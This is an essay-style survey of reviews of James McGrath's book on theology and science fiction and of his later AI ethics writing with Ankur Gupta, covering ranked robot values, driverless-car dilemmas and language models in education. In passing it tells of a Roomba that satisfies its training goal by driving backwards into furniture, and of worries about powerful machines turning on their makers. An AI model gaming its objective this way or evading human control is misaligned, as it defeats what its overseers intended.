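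The book's omission of scholarship is harder to excuse than its omission of novels. Fayter agrees with McGrath that Christians have many ways to fit extraterrestrial life into their theology, but complains that he cites none of the work on it by the theologian Ted Peters and others. He says chapter five also ignores the scholarly literature. Fayter makes allowances because the publisher gave McGrath little room and McGrath is open about his modest aims. But a footnote takes only one line, the series promises "academic rigor" as well as readability, and its nonspecialist readers most need to be told what to read next. The complaint therefore stands even if one judges the book only by its own aims.

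### Novels that attack religion

Fayter's most serious objection is that McGrath hardly discusses anti-religious science fiction, which challenges his view of theology and the genre as creative partners. Fayter's examples include Michael Moorcock's *Behold the Man* (1969), in which a time traveller looks for Jesus, finds a man incapable of the role, takes it on himself and is crucified. Another is James Morrow's *Towing Jehovah* (1994), which begins with God's dead body floating in the Atlantic.

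Cornwall seems to contradict Fayter by reporting that chapter three discusses the genre's anti-religious reputation and its many gods who turn out to be aliens, but the two reviewers may have different stories in mind. A story that reveals Apollo to be an alien doesn't challenge the Christian God, and many Christians would approve of it, whereas Moorcock and Morrow attack the religion their readers might hold.

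Such novels cannot refute McGrath's claim that integration would be best, because that claim is about how things ought to be, but they are hard to describe as collaboration. *Behold the Man* closely resembles the thought experiment about visiting the tomb of Jesus that McGrath proposed in 2014, and a Christian reading it has to consider how much depends on who was crucified. A theologian can learn a good deal from the novel, but only in the way one learns from an opponent.

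Fayter has a smaller reservation about Barbour's four models, which he accepts as a starting point but calls "quite problematic" from the standpoint of the history of science, without elaborating. Historians commonly object that the models treat science and religion as two fixed things, although the boundary between them has changed over time. Isaac Newton, for example, considered reasoning about God from nature part of natural philosophy, so asking whether his science was in dialogue with his religion assumes a division he didn't make. The objection matters little for McGrath's book, because he uses the models to sort present-day attitudes to a modern genre, not to write history.

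### Is "theology" the right word?

Wright wondered whether McGrath chose the word "theology" only because he had already used "religion" in the title of the 2011 collection. In the passage that McGrath quotes, Wright found McGrath's use of the term less systematic and less centred on God than one might expect. Wright thought "theologies", "belief systems" or "religion" would have been better for a book about many traditions.

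McGrath had answered part of this in the introduction, where he defends a definition of theology broad enough for many views of the divine. His reasons are open to dispute, but they show that he was not only avoiding a title he had used before. The publisher's series may also explain the title, since it already included a volume called *Theology and Culture*.

Nothing in the introduction answers the complaint that the book is unsystematic, and McGrath's own definition of theology strengthens the complaint because it requires theology to be systematic. A systematic treatment of the soul, for example, would have to settle on one account of it and work out what that account implies for clones, transporter passengers and androids. A short book for readers of every tradition cannot do this for each tradition. McGrath leaves the work to readers and ends each chapter with questions for reflection.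 The book therefore prepares people to do theology more than it does theology itself, which fits Wright's remark that nobody should open it expecting theological answers. Wright adds that it stays true to its goal of raising questions.

"Theologies" is the best of Wright's three alternatives. McGrath practically adopts it when he writes that he aims to discuss how "diverse theologies may engage with science fiction". "Religion" would lose the emphasis on what readers themselves believe, though it would suit the contents, and McGrath says the book should be just as useful to people in religious studies.

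### Short, and short of examples

Hlinak, on the blog Pop Mythology, argued that McGrath should have discussed particular stories in more detail, especially since he included three of his own. In *Pop Mythology Reviews Theology and Science Fiction*, McGrath called this a fair point but replied that narrative detail makes a book more interesting to readers who know the story and harder to follow for those who don't. In the book's introduction, he had promised that it shouldn't matter which stories or shows a reader had seen. He could also print his own stories in full, but not other people's. He accepted a comparison of his stories to short episodes of *The Twilight Zone*, but added that younger readers may never have seen the series, which he took as support for his decision to limit discussion of particular stories.

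It supports Hlinak at least as well. A passing reference loses readers who haven't seen the programme, and two sentences of plot would fix that. Hlinak's complaint didn't require McGrath to reprint anyone's fiction, and retelling a plot needs no permission. Fayter also regrets that McGrath had no space to give much context or description for works that readers may not know. Wartick, by contrast, praises McGrath for not assuming that readers know the entire field, but still thought the book "a tad short" with "perhaps too few examples".

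Fayter blames the publisher for the book's brevity. By his count, the discussion fills only 92 pages, and chapters begin and end on pages that are at least half empty. But McGrath decided how to divide the space, giving sixteen pages to his own stories and thirteen to all the topics in chapter five. Including some fiction made sense because the book argues that stories can do theological work, but one story would have been enough. The pages saved could have gone to the chapter that Fayter found too general.

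Cornwall was surprised to find nothing on *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, in which Captain Sisko becomes the Emissary of beings who live in a wormhole and whom the people of the planet Bajor consider divine. He excused the omission because the book is short and does not aim to discuss particular works in detail. The omission is still strange, because McGrath had used the series in the 2011 collection and it would have suited his question about gods and aliens better than most of his examples. The Bajorans call the beings Prophets and Starfleet's officers call them wormhole aliens. They largely agree about what the beings can do but disagree about whether such beings deserve worship.

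### What the reviewers wrote about artificial minds

Although the publisher advertises the book with a question about androids, the reviewers say little on the subject. Cornwall and Fayter do little more than list the topics of chapter five, though Fayter opens the review with big questions, including whether robots will develop souls and whether artificial superintelligences will supersede us. Wartick mentions "robots as gods" in passing. That theme nearly reverses the question of robot rights, since people who took a machine for a god would ask what it wanted from them. None of the three disputes anything McGrath says about artificial minds. The four endorsers do not mention the subject, and neither does the passage he quotes from Wright.

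McGrath's 2011 essay on robots was better received. Kevin Wetmore of Loyola Marymount University reviewed the earlier collection for the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*, and McGrath's post *JAAR Review of Religion and Science Fiction* quotes Wetmore as counting the essay among the best in it. McGrath made predictions in the essay and committed himself to some of them, which gave a reviewer something to react to. If chapter five of the 2016 book is as general as Fayter says, that may be why nobody argued with it.

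Fayter regretted that McGrath had no space to reflect on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, which he credits with starting science fiction's long engagement with myth and religion. The novel also bears directly on artificial minds, though Fayter doesn't make that connection. Shelley's creature can speak and reason, and he accuses his maker of abandoning him. He bases his claim on the fact that Frankenstein made him, so it doesn't depend on whether he has a soul. People discussing androids usually ask first what the android is and only then what anyone owes it. Shelley suggests that a maker, like a parent, may have duties that a stranger does not.

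### Later scholarship

Lorrimar's *Science Fiction and Christian Theology* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) covers much of the same ground but does not cite James McGrath. The only McGrath in its long reference list is Alister McGrath, a different theologian, as co-editor of a collection. Lorrimar lists another 2016 book on religion in science fiction, so James McGrath's book is unlikely to have been left out because of its age.

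Both books put theology in dialogue with science fiction, and both compare science fiction stories to thought experiments. Lorrimar takes that comparison from the philosopher Enrico Terrone and the critic David Seed, and develops the rest of the method from recent disputes about how theologians should use science. Nothing in Lorrimar's book shows that McGrath influenced it, though the lack of a citation doesn't prove that Lorrimar never read him.

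Lorrimar also does what Hlinak wanted from McGrath. Lorrimar's discussion of mind-uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer, follows Charles Stross's novel *Glasshouse* closely. It first explains the novel's world, in which people can change bodies at will and an enemy who tampers with someone's backup can rewrite their memories or run several copies of them. A reader who has never heard of Stross can follow this, so McGrath did not have to interest one group of readers and lose the other. This level of detail leaves Lorrimar room for far fewer stories in each chapter than McGrath touches on.

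Lorrimar leaves out fiction that refers explicitly to Christianity, partly because readers are tempted to take such a story for its author's considered theology. Readers are likely to take McGrath's own three stories the same way, because they follow six chapters of his opinions. On the personhood of robots, Lorrimar cites *Robot Theology* (2022) by J. K. Smith, who grants robots a "lower form" of personhood and some legal protection because they often stand in for humans, not because of any worth of their own.

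## From imagined androids to working systems: McGrath on AI, 2018 to 2026

In the 2011 essay, McGrath wanted people to think about androids before anyone could build one. By 2018 he was working with Ankur Gupta, a computer scientist at Butler, on driverless cars, which companies were already testing on the road. Their makers have to decide what the cars should do when every option will hurt somebody, but the cars don't prompt questions about souls the way androids do.

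McGrath and Gupta (2018), in *Writing a Moral Code*, largely set aside the question of robot rights. They warn that a story portraying self-aware machines cannot support the case for such rights, because it assumes that such machines are possible. By this reasoning, the trial of Data cannot be used as evidence.

### Ranking values in advance

McGrath and Gupta define a human as an agent who can change both its values and their order of priority. A robot has fixed values in a fixed order, though it may learn to serve them better. The values in any set will eventually conflict. People can wait until then to decide which value comes first, but a programmer has to decide beforehand, and leaving something out is also a decision. If a car's software ignores who the pedestrians are, its programmers have decided that all lives count equally. Most human codes, including the Torah, list commands without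 ranking them. McGrath and Gupta argue that many moral disputes are therefore between people who share the same values but rank them differently.

The article uses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as its model of a ranked code. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. The article reprints an XKCD cartoon that shows the possible orderings of the laws, with a "killbot hellscape" resulting when obedience outranks not harming people. McGrath and Gupta infer that we may have more to fear from one another than from robots. McGrath wrote in his blog post *New Article on Artificial Wisdom* (2018) that the cartoon sums up one crucial point of the article.

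To show how values can be ordered, the article uses the mathematical idea of a partial order, in which some pairs of things can be compared and others can't. Its example is strings of ones and zeros. To give this a moral reading, suppose each digit records whether an option respects a particular value. Then 1011 is better than 1001, because it does at least as well in every place and better in one. But neither 0101 nor 0011 is better, because each respects a value that the other violates, so choosing between them is a moral dilemma. Ranking the values from left to right would settle every such case. Here 0101 would be better, because it has a 1 in the first place where the two strings differ. Dictionaries order words in the same way, so the article is mistaken when it likens its own order, which leaves some pairs undecided, to a dictionary's.

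In a strict ranking, the smallest breach of the first value outweighs any breach of the second. People rarely want that, and McGrath and Gupta don't fully address the problem. In one of the article's examples, a driver breaks the speed limit to get a relative to hospital, because a life matters more than a fine. The same driver would not race past a school to save a few seconds. The driver is weighing amounts and probabilities, which a list of priorities leaves out. McGrath and Gupta partly concede this when they discuss surgery. A robot under the first law has to compare the harm of an incision with the harm of leaving a cancer in place, "according to some unspecified metric", and that metric would largely determine the moral decision.

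### A stolen sheep and a sheep in a pit

In the *Analects*, a governor praises a man who testified that his father had stolen a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, fathers and sons cover up for each other. McGrath and Gupta think both men valued impartiality and family loyalty but disagreed about which comes first. They compare this to the choice between a car that protects its passengers and one that saves as many people as possible. The comparison is useful, though a carmaker's loyalty to a customer is not much like a son's loyalty to his father.

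Their use of Plato's *Euthyphro* is less successful. Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father, and the article says that Socrates, like Confucius, puts the parent first. Socrates is surprised by the prosecution, but he never says that a parent comes first, and the dialogue ends without an answer. The article also suggests that ranking the gods might have solved the dialogue's puzzle of whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. A ranking would settle only disputes between gods, and one could still ask the same question about the highest god.

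The examples from the Gospels are the best in the article, and they count against its thesis. Jesus defends healing on the Sabbath partly by ranking the saving of life above the ban on work. But he also argues from the Sabbath's purpose, human welfare, and appeals to his hearers' willingness to pull a sheep out of a pit on that day. (The group behind one of the Dead Sea Scrolls disapproved even of that.) Someone who knows what a rule is for can handle cases that nobody ranked beforehand. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, the victim can't speak and has no clothes, so a passer-by can't tell which community he belongs to, and ranking love of neighbour first doesn't help anyone decide who counts as a neighbour.

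McGrath and Gupta write that robots which rigidly follow rules may be both unsafe and unethical, and that a truly ethical machine might have to be free to revise its own values. Such a machine would essentially be a person, and imposing unbreakable rules on it would amount to slavery, an objection McGrath had raised to Asimov's laws in 2011. If so, we can control only machines that are not fully moral. But this dilemma is less severe than it looks, because parents also give children values that some of them never abandon, and we don't consider those children enslaved.

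The article also cites pages 68 to 71 of the 2016 book, in chapter five, on how humans and robots alike define "human" so narrowly that they can justify killing their opponents.

People also react badly to choices with no good outcome. In *Star Trek*'s Kobayashi Maru exercise, a cadet must either ignore a distress call or enter a forbidden zone and risk war. Captain Kirk reprogrammed the simulation, and McGrath and Gupta say he missed the point. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot saves the detective Del Spooner from drowning instead of a girl, because his chance of survival is 45 per cent and hers is 11. Spooner thinks it should have saved her. McGrath and Gupta write that people assign blame and assess probability in ways that defy "both reason and mathematics". But Spooner's view is consistent with the mathematics if he thinks the girl's life matters a little more than four times as much as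 his own. He and the robot would then differ in their priorities, and McGrath and Gupta elsewhere ask readers to recognise such differences in one another.

McGrath and Gupta conclude that neither people nor robots decide well in every situation. They expect that having to program a robot will make people state their priorities, which the machine will then carry out faster and more precisely than a driver could. They do not expect moral leadership from robots, and they add that a clear ranking of priorities can still be a bad one.

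### The altruism knob

McGrath discussed this work in Weidenbener's *Many questions, fewer answers at intersection of AI, ethics* (2019), an Indianapolis Business Journal interview dated 29 May. He saw nothing wrong with worrying about an AI takeover but called it "very speculative". He took from *The Matrix* and *Terminator* the lesson that if we make machines more powerful than us and treat them as slaves, we shouldn't be surprised "if that comes back to haunt us".

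That warning covers only machines that resent ill treatment, or act as if they did. A powerful machine with no grievance could also do great harm by pursuing a badly specified goal. In *The Process Is the Point* (2025), McGrath and Gupta later told a story that illustrates this, though they used it to explain why students cheat. A programmer trained a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to avoid collisions, and it stayed still. When the programmer required it to cover the floor, it drove backwards into the furniture, because its collision sensors were all at the front.

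McGrath called the subject of his work with Gupta "artificial wisdom". He told the interviewer that intelligence is enough to navigate a street, while wisdom involves values and decisions that go "beyond pre-programmed choices". By this definition, the robots in the 2018 article could not be wise, because programmers fix their values in advance.

His example is a driver who meets an oncoming car just as someone steps into the road. The driver probably can't brake in time. Swerving to the right risks the driver's own life, and swerving in front of the other car uses it as a cushion. The people in the way may include a child, a pregnant woman, an elderly person and a known criminal. No driver can weigh all this in a second, but programmers have to decide in advance whether any of it should count.

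Because people disagree, McGrath mentioned a proposal to give the car's user a knob to set how altruistic the car is. At the altruistic end, the car would sacrifice its user to spare three others, and a user with family aboard might choose a less altruistic setting. One way to build such a knob would be to let it set how many strangers' lives count as much as one passenger's, a weight that a strict ranking lacks. Suppose the car must kill either its only passenger or three pedestrians. At one to one it spares the pedestrians, and at four to one it spares the passenger. With four people aboard, it spares the passengers even at one to one.

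Each user's setting endangers other people. In crashes like this one, three of the four people at risk are on foot. Anyone who doesn't know which of the four they will be is safer if every user chooses one to one. But each user is even safer if everyone else chooses one to one and they don't. In a survey cited in the 2018 article, people agreed that cars which minimise deaths are the most moral, but preferred a car that would protect them. The article therefore casts doubt on letting users choose their own settings, because this would probably make driverless cars less safe. McGrath did not repeat this doubt in the interview.

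McGrath illustrated the problem of biased data by imagining software that studies everyone who has run a 150-year-old company to learn what makes a good chief executive. The software would suggest white men, though nobody programmed it to. The 2018 article adds that people may trust such a result the way they trust a calculator, even when someone has entered the wrong numbers. McGrath was less sure how far programmers should correct for bias, since people disagree about what is fair.

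He hoped that an AI could help with such disagreements by simulating the results of different ethical systems and comparing them. In *Interview in Latest Issue of the Indianapolis Business Journal* (2019), he called this a "tantalizing suggestion" and asked readers what they thought. A simulation could estimate how many people would die at each setting of the knob, but it could not choose between ethical systems. They differ on what makes an outcome good, and in some of them outcomes are not all that matters, so anyone deciding how to score the simulation would already have chosen a system.

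### What a language model is

McGrath and Gupta were planning a book on such topics when ChatGPT appeared. At times McGrath felt sure that it must really understand and reason, and Gupta explained to him how it worked. In September 2025 they published a different book, *Real Intelligence*, for teachers. In it they argue that teachers and students misunderstand what AI is in the same way.

Its first chapter, *Understanding Generative AI*, describes a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as an imitator of human speech. Training adjusts the weights in a neural network until the program predicts well which words come next. A mechanism called self-attention lets it connect words that are far apart. According to McGrath and Gupta, the program learns which words go together but not what they mean, and it has no thoughts, knowledge or feelings. Much of its output is true because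 much of what people write is true, but it cannot tell true from false, so it can cite an invented court case as fluently as a real one.

This is a plausible explanation of the errors, but it does not prove that a model cannot reason. Knowing how a system is trained is not enough to know what it has to learn to do well. Predicting the last line of a proof, for example, is easier for a system that can follow the proof. The chapter's reply is that a model that appears to reason is mimicking humans, who can reason, but the chapter includes no test for distinguishing very good mimicry of reasoning from reasoning.

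McGrath was more tentative in *Can a Chatbot Reason?*, a July 2025 post about a Reddit discussion in which the other person had cited research by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's researchers had replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. McGrath replied that the two pairs of names occur in similar patterns in the training data, so one would expect changing one name to change the other. This explains how the model learned the connection, but using a connection to reach an answer may be part of reasoning.

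McGrath also compared the chatbot to a chess program, which plays as if it wanted to win without having desires. The comparison works for desires but not for reasoning, since the program can find the winning move without wanting to win. He suspects that crucial aspects of human reasoning depend on conscious experience, but expects this to be hard to prove to a sceptic. He denies, though "not adamantly", that imitating language will consistently accomplish what human reasoning does.

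*Real Intelligence* also returns to science fiction, but describes nothing there as quite like a language model. The computer in *Star Trek* gives stiff, mechanical answers. A chatbot aboard the *Enterprise* would be better company but need a human fact-checker, though in an emergency a quick answer that is probably right might be worth having.

### Lifting the weights yourself

McGrath and Gupta compare a student who hands in a chatbot's essay to one who brings a robotic arm to a weightlifting class. The arm can lift fifty pounds, but the student gets no stronger. They reject software that claims to detect AI writing, and they do not think policing students' use of AI is the solution. They would rather change the assignments, for example by having students correct a chatbot's text or work in local archives.

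They also think students who cheat are often responding rationally to how teachers grade them, as the Roomba did to its instructions. They quote the teacher John Warner, who asked first-year students whether they would accept an A for a course with no classes, work or learning. At first 60 to 65 per cent said yes, and six or seven years later 85 per cent did.

The book's second argument is that students who rely on AI for easy work will fail later, when the work exceeds what AI can do. This argument gets weaker as AI improves, but the weightlifting argument does not, because people don't build muscle by having a robotic arm lift the weights, however strong the arm is.

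### What has dated by late 2026

The book's account of what AI can do is already its most outdated part. As evidence of AI's limits, the book cites a test of expert-level science questions on which the best model in November 2023 scored only slightly above non-experts using Google. OpenAI reported in September 2024, a year before the book came out, that its o1 model had beaten experts with doctorates on a subset of the same questions. McGrath and Gupta also write that language models "are not generating new knowledge" and that doing so will always require humans. They discount AI's discovery of proteins that do not exist in nature because people set the task and recognised the results' value. That shows that people took the initiative, but not that they already had the knowledge. The book's warning that fluent text may be false has held up better because it does not depend on AI being weak.

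The book's reassurance about the danger from AI rests on the same account. Its first chapter says that "the sky is not falling" because of the limits of language models. This reassurance weakens as the models improve, however well people treat them.

McGrath makes his position on personhood plain in the title of a lecture, "AI Isn't God (or Even Human)", which he announced along with the book. He has kept writing about AI in 2026, in posts such as *Five Stages of AI Grief* and *Does AI Write Better Than Students?*, which begins with an opinion piece by Butler's president on how unprepared universities are.

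The 2018 article classed an agent that follows immutable laws as a tool, and one that can do more as probably a person. Language models do not fit this division. According to America's *Is a chatbot a tool or a person?*, Anthropic trains its model, Claude, with a "constitution" written for it that explains what kind of creature it should be. This document is far from a fixed list of ranked laws, so Claude would be a candidate for personhood by the 2018 test, even though by the account in *Real Intelligence* it has no thoughts at all.
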